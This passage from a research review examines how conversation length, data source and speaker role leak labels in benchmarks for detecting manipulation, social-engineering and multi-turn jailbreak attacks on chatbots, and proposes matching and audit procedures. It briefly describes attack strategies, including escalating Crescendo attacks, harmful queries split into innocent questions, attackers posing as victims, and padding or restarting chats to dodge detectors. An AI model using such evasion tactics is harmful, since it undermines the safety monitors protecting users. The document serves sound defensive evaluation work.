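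Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, wanted more realistic conversations with more than two people. Their dataset, MultiManip, has 220 dialogues, balanced between manipulative and harmless, from transcripts of *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants scheme to vote one another out. A Llama model extracted candidate dialogues from the transcripts, using a separate prompt for each class, and five students labeled them.

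Both prompts required three participants who each speak more than once, so at least six utterances, and both included a sample layout with exactly six. If the model copied the layout, utterance counts are nearly equal in the two classes, although nobody seems to have planned this as a length control. Khanna and colleagues don't report lengths by class. Using two prompts also reintroduces a small source difference, because a model may cut a scene differently when searching for intimidation than when searching for ordinary talk. The prompts also specified different markers before the extracts, one asterisk for manipulative dialogues and three for harmless ones. Any markers left after cleaning would nearly reveal the label.

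The detectors here are models prompted to name the manipulation techniques in each dialogue, so they can't have learned the dataset's quirks from a training set. Their scores are also low. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.42 with the prompting method that Khanna and colleagues propose. If accuracy means the share of dialogues labeled exactly right, answering "no manipulation" every time would score about 0.50.

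For an older dataset, *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), Justine Zhang and colleagues paired each Wikipedia discussion that turned into a personal attack with a civil one from the same talk page. This controls for topic, at least roughly. Classifiers had to predict the outcome from only the opening comment and the first reply, so they couldn't use a discussion's final length. Those two messages can still differ in length between the discussions that turned into attacks and the civil ones.

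### Ten turns with a recruiter

Simulation gives tighter control over both authorship and length. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses one model, Mixtral-8x22B, to play both sides of LinkedIn conversations. The first agent is a recruiter, a journalist or someone offering academic funding. The second is the person they contact, with a personality such as "highly agreeable" or "disorganised". In 900 conversations, the first agent secretly tries to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property. For the 450 benign conversations, the researchers kept the first agent's role but removed the malicious intent from its instructions.

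The dataset from Kumarage and colleagues meets most of the conditions for a matched-generator negative, including live replies on both sides. The same side opens the conversation in both classes, so the classes can't be distinguished by who speaks first. Every conversation uses its full budget of ten turns, so turn count should have an AUROC of 0.5. Text length could still differ between classes because a single message can run to 4,000 tokens, and Kumarage and colleagues don't report text length by class.

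Fixing the number of turns can also affect the text. A friendly exchange with a recruiter might end naturally after four turns, and the agents would then have to fill six more, probably with thanks and good wishes. A real scammer moves on after a firm refusal, but the simulated one is instructed never to give up and still has turns left. Kumarage and colleagues found failed attacks easier to detect than partly successful ones, because the attacker kept repeating increasingly open requests. Some of that repetition may come from the fixed length, and it may reveal an attack's outcome as turn count did in PsychoPass.

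Removing the malicious intent seems to have changed tone and detail too. The malicious prompt describes an attacker who is "highly aggressive and stealthy". The published prompts with no malicious aim, apparently those for the benign conversations, contain nothing about persistence and instruct the agent to make up an employer and a background for the person it contacts. A classifier could use these differences without detecting the attempt to steal information.

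The makeup of the test set, which affects any baseline, is unclear. Kumarage and colleagues describe 900 test conversations, two thirds of them malicious. But GPT-4o, prompted without examples, had an accuracy of 0.520 and an F1 of 0.077 on the journalist conversations. These figures imply that it correctly flagged about 2% of all the journalist conversations as malicious and misclassified 48%. Every malicious conversation must fall into one of these two groups, so at most half of the journalist conversations can be malicious. The scores fit a test set with 100 malicious and 100 benign conversations for each role.

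Labeling every conversation malicious would give an F1 of 0.80 on the mix they describe and 0.67 on a balanced one. Their detector, SE-OmniGuard, which is given the target's personality in advance, scored 0.815, hardly better than this trivial rule on the first mix but clearly better on the second. If the test set was balanced, SE-OmniGuard flagged about 42% of the harmless funding conversations but only 5% of the harmless journalist ones. A genuine funder has good reason to ask about money and research plans, and harmless conversations without this kind of role would not have revealed these false positives.

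### Which side the user is on

In the preprint *HRGuard*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) study AI assistants that help a user manipulate someone else, such as a partner or a match on a dating site. They present 1,000 dialogues of exactly five turns each. In half, the user is an attacker who wants, for example, a schedule of messages to keep a lonely person attached. In the other half, the user is a potential victim who wants help recognising pressure or setting a boundary. The assistant should refuse the attackers and help the victims.

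In every dialogue, the user gives context, makes a request, presses further, asks for a plan and makes a final request. Turn count therefore can't distinguish attackers from victims, though Tan and colleagues don't report the amount of text for each role. Speaker role is the more likely shortcut. Attackers in the published dialogues write sentences such as "I want to make a money request feel emotionally reasonable", while victims write "I am worried because they". A classifier could rely on "I want" and "I am worried" without using the kind of help requested.

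Sometimes the role may be visible before the user has asked for anything. In both sample dialogues with attackers, the opening message includes "The other person has shown that", while the one sample with a victim has "For context, they" instead. Three samples are too few to establish a pattern in 1,000 dialogues, but a word-counting baseline on the first message could test for one.

Topic may also reveal the role. Of the nine categories, financial grooming has 200 dialogues and the other eight have 100 each. Each role has 500 dialogues, which would fit a design with five blocks of 100 per role. If Tan and colleagues used that design, each of the eight smaller categories belongs to a single role, and topic alone identifies the role in at least 80% of the dialogues. A table of categories by role would show whether this is the case.

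An assistant can reasonably consider a user's stated role, and most people who say they are worried probably are, but a role is easy to fake. An attacker can claim to be receiving guilt-inducing messages and ask for examples to help recognise them. The dataset doesn't seem to include attackers who pose as victims, or victims who sound cold and calculating. Those cases would show whether a detector is responding to harmful requests or only to roles.

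HRGuard, the system that Tan and colleagues propose, doesn't train on these dialogues, so it can't have learned their phrases. In the main experiments, however, it receives the role (attacker or victim) as an input and skips the check for victims' dialogues, which makes the false-positive rate zero by construction. In this setup, with a Llama model, it intervened in 49.5% of all dialogues, or 99% of attackers' dialogues. Without the role label, it missed no more attackers, but it wrongly blocked 7.6% of victims' dialogues with Llama and 5.2% with a DeepSeek model. HRGuard therefore separates the two roles well without being told which is which. No one has measured how well a simple search for role phrases would do on the same dialogues.

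Half of the dataset is paraphrased to make requests less direct, which is the closest it comes to testing the effect of wording. A version of HRGuard that checks the user's messages before the model replies let no harmful help through on four models when attackers used the direct wording. With the paraphrases, between 5.2% and 11.6% of attackers got harmful help, so explicit wording had clearly made the task easier. The paraphrases don't remove the shortcut, though, because they keep the user's role recognisable with phrases such as "What I am trying to do is" for one attacker and "The specific issue is that they" for one victim.

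Fixing the length at five turns also hides how HRGuard would behave in longer conversations. It gives every turn a risk score *r* and keeps a running total that fades by 15% per turn:

c_t = max(0, 0.85 × c_{t−1} + r_t)

HRGuard intervenes when a single turn scores 5 or more, when the total reaches 6, or when certain serious signs appear. Suppose every turn gives a user slightly doubtful but mostly protective advice. A harm rating of 1, which is too low to count as harmful, adds 2 points, and the protective advice subtracts 1, so each turn scores 1. After five turns the total is 3.7 and the conversation passes. At turn 15 the total reaches 6 and HRGuard blocks the conversation, although nothing in it has changed. A benchmark with only five-turn dialogues can't detect this kind of false alarm.

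Most of the attacks can be detected without a running total. When HRGuard checks the model's replies, it first intervenes around turn two on average. With Llama, the serious signs alone triggered it in 45.5% of all dialogues, compared with 49.5% for the full set of rules. The user's second message usually already contains the manipulative request, so the dataset tests gradual escalation less than its five-step script suggests.

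### Five questions cut to three

*Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures* (Kumar and Cummings, 2026) is about detecting people who seek dangerous information through a series of innocent-looking questions. A small Mistral model wrote 60 sets of five questions that approach bomb-making indirectly. In a study, 52 participants found the questions somewhat more suspicious together than one at a time. The largest average increase for any version of the prompt used to generate them was 0.71 on a seven-point scale.

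The detector, described in a preprint, turns each question into a vector and computes seven numbers for the set. Three describe how the questions are arranged around a target topic: how fully they surround it, the ratio of the shortest to the longest distance from it, and how nearly they lie on a straight line. The other four summarise how similar the questions are to one another. A small neural network then classifies the set.

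Kumar and Cummings tested the detector on all five questions and on only the first three, in the original wording and reworded.

| Questions | Deceptive sets caught | Control sets flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 16 of 18 | 4 of 45 | 0.842 |
| Five, reworded | 14 of 18 | 5 of 45 | 0.757 |
| First three | 16 of 18 | 9 of 45 | 0.744 |
| First three, reworded | 18 of 18 | 6 of 45 | 0.857 |

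(The text of the preprint gives 0.864 for the second row, but the counts imply 0.757.)

Cutting every set from five questions to three lowered F1 from 0.842 to 0.744, entirely by adding false alarms. Because all sets started at the same length, this excluded none of them, unlike the six-turn cut in PsychoPass, and the number of questions can't predict the label before or after the cut. If the drop were reliable, it would show that three questions carry less information than five.

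The difference of five false alarms among 45 control sets is probably not statistically significant. Even if all five came from sets the detector had previously passed, and no set changed in the other direction, an exact test would give a *p*-value of 0.06. The last row of the table also has the highest F1 of the four, although truncation and rewording each lowered it when applied alone. With only 18 deceptive sets, it is hard to say whether truncation had any effect.

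Length would become a problem if the detector had to handle sets of different sizes, because some of its features vary with the number of questions. One is the ratio of the shortest to the longest distance from the topic. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the shortest and longest among five questions are typically about 1.17 and 1.83, a ratio of 0.64. With three questions, they are about 1.25 and 1.75, a ratio of 0.71. The ratio rises even though the questions are of the same kind, because fewer draws produce less extreme values. The highest and lowest similarity between questions shift for the same reason.

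Source and topic are a larger worry than length in the existing data. Mistral wrote all the deceptive sets, and they share one subject, explosives. Of the 149 control sets, 139 come from MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations on many subjects, and Kumar and Cummings wrote the other ten by hand. Five questions that a model writes together about one subject will usually resemble one another more than five messages from an ordinary chat, where a user might ask for a recipe and then say "make it shorter". Four of the seven features measure this resemblance directly. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise a coherent list of questions, or closeness to the subject of explosives, rather than deception.

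Text length could also reveal the class. Mistral's published questions are single sentences, while messages in a general chat benchmark can be much longer or shorter. Kumar and Cummings report no text lengths for either class. They also kept 13 deceptive sets that break the rule against naming the forbidden subject, so a search for words such as "bomb" might find about a fifth of the positives.

A better control would be to have Mistral write a set of five questions about each of many harmless subjects, with the same instructions to conceal the purpose. A set of indirect questions about planning a surprise party, for example, would have the same generator, format and coherence as the bomb-making sets. If the detector also flagged the harmless sets, its geometric signature would indicate indirect questioning in general and not harmful intent. Some of the harmless sets would also have to be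 about chemistry, to rule out the possibility that the detector responds only to subjects close to bomb-making.

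## How to match conversations and check that the match worked

Kumar and Cummings gave every set the same number of questions but reported no text lengths, and many designers who control length do the same. To match lengths, a designer first has to decide what to count. They can then select benign conversations whose lengths match those of the attacks, pair conversations one by one, or generate both classes at specified lengths.

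### Turns and tokens

Turns are the easiest unit to count, but they are a poor measure of the amount of text. Conversations in Hu and colleagues' benchmark average 9.3 messages and about 1,962 tokens, or roughly 210 tokens per message, but a single message can be one word or a pasted essay.

Suppose every conversation in a test set has eight turns. Attackers write 60 tokens per message and get replies of 300, while ordinary users write 20 and get 150. The attacks then have 2,880 tokens and the benign conversations 1,360. Turn count scores 0.5 and token count scores close to 1.0.

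Total token counts can also hide a difference between the classes. If attackers write 100 tokens per message and get 200 back, and ordinary users write 50 and get 250, both classes have 300 tokens per turn, but the length of the user's messages still separates them. A designer should therefore count the user's and the model's tokens separately.

Matching all of these exactly is rarely possible, so it makes sense to match turns exactly and tokens within a tolerance. For example, *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026), a study of software that looks for security flaws in code, treats two pieces of code as equally long if the logarithms of their lengths differ by at most 0.05, which means the lengths differ by at most about 5%.

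### Sampling benign conversations to fit the attacks

This method suits a designer who has a fixed set of attacks and a large pool of chat logs.

1. Split the data into training and test sets, and do the remaining steps separately in each.
2. Work out what share of the attacks has each number of turns.
3. Count the benign conversations with each number of turns, and divide each count by the attacks' share at that length. The smallest result is the size of the largest benign set that can match.
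4. Draw that many benign conversations at random, in the attacks' proportions.
5. Compare token counts. If they differ, repeat the procedure with groups defined by both turns and tokens.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 attacks have two turns and 80 have eight, while 80 of the 100 benign conversations have two turns and 20 have eight. Step 3 gives 80/0.2 = 400 for two turns and 20/0.8 = 25 for eight. The smaller result is the limit, so the matched set has 25 benign conversations, 5 with two turns and 20 with eight. Matching keeps all the attacks but drops three quarters of the benign conversations.

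This loss hardly matters when there are millions of logs to draw on, as there were for the WildChat sample in the GradSafe study. But matching still makes the sample less realistic. People who chat for eight turns are probably doing different things from people who ask one question and leave, so the false-positive rate on the matched sample will differ from the rate on ordinary traffic.

Broad length bands make sampling easier but match conversations less closely, especially when the last band has no upper limit, as in Sheta and colleagues' sample.

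### Pairing each attack with one benign conversation

Pairing gives closer matches, because it can take topic and tokens into account for each attack.

1. For each attack, list the benign conversations with the same number of turns and similar token counts.
2. Start with the attack that has the fewest candidates, so that easily matched attacks don't use up the only partner for a difficult one.
3. Choose the candidate closest in topic and remove it from the pool.
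4. Drop any attack without a partner, and publish how many were dropped and how long they were.
5. Keep both members of a pair on the same side of the train-test split.

In the same example, pairing produces 20 short pairs and 20 long ones. It drops 60 attacks, all with eight turns, so the share of attacks that are short rises from a fifth to half. If short attacks are easier or harder to detect than long ones, the result changes for a reason unrelated to the leak.

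The two procedures are about equally precise here. With either 100 attacks and 25 benign conversations or 40 of each, a detector that guesses at random would score between roughly 0.37 and 0.63 in 19 samples out of 20. Pairing also lets a designer report how often an attack scores higher than the benign conversation it is paired with, a measure that removes much of the variation between topics.

### When the lengths barely overlap

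If benign chats rarely go past five turns and attacks rarely finish sooner, a matched set will consist of the shortest attacks and the longest benign chats, neither of which is typical. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalous text, includes a matched comparison that kept only 30% of the usable inputs from a spam dataset. Scores that were strong on the unmatched data were no longer strong in this comparison. The paper warns that the matched result describes the shared lengths and not the dataset as a whole.

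Loosening the tolerance brings in more pairs but also brings back the length difference. It is more useful to publish the share of each class that remained after matching and to generate or collect more conversations at the missing lengths. When the two classes' lengths don't overlap, as in CoSafe, a comparison at equal length requires new conversations.

Cutting conversations short is tempting because it seems to keep everything. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of detectors of machine-written text, the researchers cut some machine texts to 50, 100 and 200 words and then cut the human texts to the same lengths. That works because half of a human essay is still human writing. Half of a Crescendo attack may be a harmless history lesson, and a detector that passes it has made no mistake. (The six-turn subset of PsychoPass avoided this problem by predicting success among attacks,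 but it lost most of the successes.)

Cutting benign conversations short is safer because they stay benign, but it only helps when they are the longer class. It also leaves them unfinished, while a successful attack ends with the answer the attacker wanted, so a detector could learn to tell the two apart by the last message.

A length limit can also make two classes look matched. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that 99.45% of one model's answers on one dataset reached the limit of 256 tokens, which ruled out a comparison across lengths. Without the limit, some of those answers might have been much longer than others.

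### Generating both classes to set lengths

A designer who generates the conversations can make length independent of class from the start.

1. Choose several lengths across the range that the detector will have to handle.
2. Write harmful and harmless goals, and assign a length to each goal at random before generating anything.
3. Run the same program on both kinds of goal, with the same models and the same token limits.
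4. Stop each conversation at its assigned length, whether or not it has reached its goal.
5. If a run crashes or a filter rejects it, discard its counterpart in the other class too.
6. Measure the lengths again, because models don't always follow instructions about them.

This takes more computing time but does not reduce the sample size. The loss of realism is larger, because a conversation that must last eight turns may be padded with pleasantries or continue after the attacker has won. Step 4 also changes what the labels mean, since the positives are now conversations with a harmful aim, including some that failed. A designer who wants only successful attacks has to select them afterwards and check the lengths again, because success may be more common in longer runs.

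Using conversations of several lengths is important because a detector trained on one length may fail on others, as CRA-Net's threshold seemed to on three-turn dialogues. Mishra and colleagues released only eight-turn sessions, but the template they describe for fragmentation attacks can also produce sessions of 12, 16 or 20 turns, so generating a more varied set should take little extra work.

### AUROC at equal length

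A designer doesn't have to discard anything to test a detector at equal length. Within-length AUROC uses all the conversations but compares an attack only with benign conversations of the same length. If there are *a* attacks and *b* benign conversations at length ℓ, and the AUROC among them is A, then

within-length AUROC = Σ (a_ℓ × b_ℓ × A_ℓ) / Σ (a_ℓ × b_ℓ)

The measure is the share of equal-length pairs in which the attack scores higher, with ties counted as half. Lengths that occur in only one class contribute no pairs. If no length occurs in both classes, the measure is undefined.

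In the 100-against-100 example, the attack is longer in 64% of pairs, the same length in 32% and shorter in 4%. Take a detector that ranks conversations by turn count first, and that is right 60% of the time when turn counts are equal. Its overall AUROC is

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.60 = 0.832

and its within-length AUROC is 0.60. A second detector ignores length and ranks the attack higher in 75% of pairs, whatever their lengths. It scores 0.75 on both measures. The overall figure puts the first detector ahead, although the second is much better at telling an attack from a benign conversation of the same length.

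Matching the sample gives a slightly different result from the within-length figure, which leaves out pairs of unequal length. Matched samples still contain those pairs, and a detector that scores longer conversations higher gets half of them right. On the set of 100 attacks and 25 benign conversations, the first detector therefore scores 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.568.

It is also a little more precise here because it uses all 200 conversations. Random guessing would give a within-length AUROC between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 19 out of 20 samples, so the first detector's 0.60 is still barely distinguishable from chance.

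Exact matching is practical for turns but not for tokens, so researchers usually group conversations of similar length. These groups can easily be too wide. *UMAS* (2026), which predicts whether cooperating language models have answered correctly, splits answers into four groups by length. Length alone scored 0.663 on the full data and 0.560 within the groups, so more than a third of its margin over chance remained. Anyone who reports a within-length AUROC should also report the length-only baseline within the same groups.

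Narrower groups contain fewer conversations each. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes a procedure that uses the fewest groups that satisfy certain conditions, including that the detector's scores hardly correlate with length inside any group and that each group contains at least 25 pairs of a positive and a negative. A group with only five positives and five negatives has 25 pairs, but random guessing on ten conversations can easily score 0.3 or 0.7.

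The weights also matter when a detector does better at some lengths than at others. Suppose it scores 0.90 on 90 short attacks and 90 short benign conversations, and 0.60 on 10 long ones of each class. Weighting by pairs, as in the formula above, gives 0.896. Weighting by conversations, as in *UMAS*, gives 0.87. *Mitigating fix reversal* takes a plain average over five length groups, which would give 0.75 if applied to these two. None of these is wrong, but a reader needs the separate scores to see that the detector does worse on long conversations.

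### Why deleting the length feature doesn't work

Withholding a conversation's length from the detector may not remove the confound. In PsychoPass, leaving out turn count changed nothing because path length took its place. Word-based features can also reflect length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examines signals that predict whether a model has solved a mathematics problem. The number of hedging words in the output, such as "maybe" and "wait", had an AUROC of 0.807 for one model. Longer outputs contained more of these words, and after the researchers removed the part of the count that output length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474.

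Dividing a count by conversation length helps, but the result can still reveal something about the length. In a two-turn conversation, the share of turns that contain a hedge can only be 0, ½ or 1, so a share of ⅛ shows that the conversation was longer. Minimums, maximums and measures of spread also change with the number of turns.

Another option is to subtract a trend line for length from the detector's score, as Gjølbye and colleagues did for directness. A line fitted to both classes can remove real evidence of an attack along with the effect of length, but fitting it to the benign conversations alone avoids most of this problem. *Mitigating fix reversal* similarly measures how strongly a detector depends on length using only code without security flaws. A straight line still can't remove a nonlinear dependence, and its values are only guesses at lengths where there are no benign conversations.

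### An audit before publication

The first check is to use turn count and token count separately as detection scores, without training anything. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that, in tests of methods for detecting false statements by a Llama model, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.671 over three sets of questions, nearly the same as the 0.678 of eRank, a much more elaborate method. An AUROC near 0.5 is a good sign but doesn't prove that the lengths match, because very short and very long attacks can cancel out, as they may in FragBench. Scoring each conversation by how far its length is from the benign median would reveal such a mismatch.

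The next step is to train a small classifier on everything that can be measured without reading the words, including turn count, the tokens on each side, the lengths of the first and last messages, and who speaks last. The seven-number baseline for prompt-injection probes is a good example to follow. If this classifier does nearly as well as the detector, the benchmark can't show that the detector uses the content of the conversation. If it does much better than a classifier trained only on turn and token counts, something in the format reveals the class.

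When attacks and benign conversations share no source, a classifier that predicts the source is also predicting the label, so a high score could reflect differences in source or differences between attacks and benign conversations. A cleaner test, suggested earlier for matched negatives, is to have a classifier distinguish the attack program's harmless conversations from the benign set. Because both sets are harmless, a score well above 0.5 must come from differences in source, topic or format.

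Classifiers are good at identifying which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier did this with 96.6% accuracy, using features of a language model's internal states. The researchers then removed the 16 directions in those states that best predicted the dataset. Detection of malicious prompts in datasets left out of training fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, but it rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. The information that identifies the source seems to overlap with the information that indicates harm, so it is better to fix the data than to remove these directions, and to test on a dataset not used in training.

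The fourth check is to publish results with and without matching. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend this and treat the gap between the two results as a measure of how serious the confound is. The measure is rough, because matching also changes which conversations are in the test, but it is still useful for comparing detectors. In *UMAS*, the proposed method's lead over the best alternative shrank from 11.95 points to 8.20 within length groups, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

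The table shows how to read these checks together. The figures are invented AUROCs, and "equal length" means equal turns and similar token counts.

| Turns alone | Tokens alone | Harmless conversations from the two sources | Detector, all pairs | Detector, equal length | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.60 | The detector relies mostly on length |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.62 | Turns match, but the amount of text still leaks |
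| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | The benchmark leaks length, but this detector doesn't need it |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | The detector may be recognising the source |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | The detector probably responds to the attack |

Finally, a benchmark should report the false-positive rate for each band of conversation lengths, because developers can't work out the rate for their own users from a single overall figure. For example, a detector might flag 1% of benign conversations with up to three turns, 4% of those with four to seven and 15% of longer ones. It would then flag 2.2% of benign conversations on a service where these bands make up 80%, 15% and 5% of traffic, but 8.9% on a service where they make up 20%, 30% and 50%.

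Each length band needs enough conversations for a precise estimate. Even if a detector flags none of 300 conversations, its true flag rate could be about 1%. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUROC by length band for two detectors of false statements, but the band for the longest tenth has only 31 cases. The detectors scored 0.865 and 0.803 there, with margins of 0.080 and 0.106, and the paper notes that these are too wide to show which detector is better at that length. Its table also lists the proportions of the two classes in each band, which few papers do. One class grows from 45% of the shortest quarter to 70% of the longest, so readers can see that length predicts the label.

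### Whether length is fair evidence

The objection that length can be real evidence applies to matching too. If attacks naturally run longer than ordinary chats, a length-matched test underrates a detector that uses length.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) makes a case of this kind. Its method compares how likely a text is under different assumptions about which model wrote it, and the score grows with the length of the answer. The paper keeps the raw score because the method is not told in advance which model writes longer answers, so any help from length is fair. It also reports the scores with length removed. For single answers, most changed by no more than 0.01, although one fell from 0.88 to 0.81. Publishing both seems right, and the small differences make the argument easy to accept.

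*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* also suggests that length can be a real signal in one setting and still mislead in another. On one set of competition mathematics problems, output length predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.965, and this was not an artifact of how the data were collected. But length carried over to other kinds of problem worse than any other signal. It lost more predictive power than the others for six of the eight models, and was practically tied for the largest loss for the other two.

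How much a conversation's length helps detect an attack depends on how much more common that length is among attacks than among benign conversations. If half of real attacks last at least five turns but only a tenth of benign conversations do, a conversation that long is five times as likely among attacks. Where 1% of conversations are attacks, learning that one is long raises the probability that it is an attack from 1% to 4.8%, which is useful but far too low to justify blocking anyone.

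Matching doesn't have to discard this information for good. A developer can train a detector on matched data, so that its score reflects content alone, and then add the evidence from length:

log-odds of attack = content score + log(share of attacks with this length / share of benign conversations with this length)

The content score must be in log-odds and account for how common attacks are. The second term should come from the service's own traffic, because the ratio in a benchmark depends on its designers' choices. If the benchmark ratio is five and the true ratio is one, the detector will overstate the odds of an attack fivefold in every long chat.

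Which class is longer depends on the benchmark. On average, the successful Crescendo attacks in PsychoPass and the GradSafe study are longer than the chats in the first WildChat release but shorter than those in ShareChat, while the attacks in SafeMTData are longer than both. Stopping rules explain some of this. The longest successful attack that Sheta and colleagues recorded took seven of the ten turns allowed, because the program stopped as soon as an attack succeeded. A human attacker might well continue after getting a forbidden answer.

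There seems to be no public measurement of how long attacks on deployed chatbots run. The closest is the small WildChat search by Mishra and colleagues, in which escalating conversations tended to be somewhat longer than harmless ones. Escalation takes at least two turns, so their definition may account for part of that difference. Moderation labels also don't show whether anyone was attempting an attack.

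Such a measurement should be possible. Kale and Vishwanath cite studies that estimated prompt injection rates of around 1% in résumés and less on web pages. A company could estimate the rate of attacks in its chat logs by having people label a random sample from each length band, then weighting the bands by their share of traffic. If 1% of conversations were attacks, labeling 10,000 would find about 100 attacks. Labeling only the conversations that an existing detector had flagged would be much cheaper, but if the detector flags long conversations more readily, the attacks found would be mostly long ones.

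Even a good measurement would go out of date, because attackers can easily change the length of their conversations. If they learn that long conversations attract attention, they can start a new chat halfway through, and if short ones attract attention, they can add a few unrelated questions.
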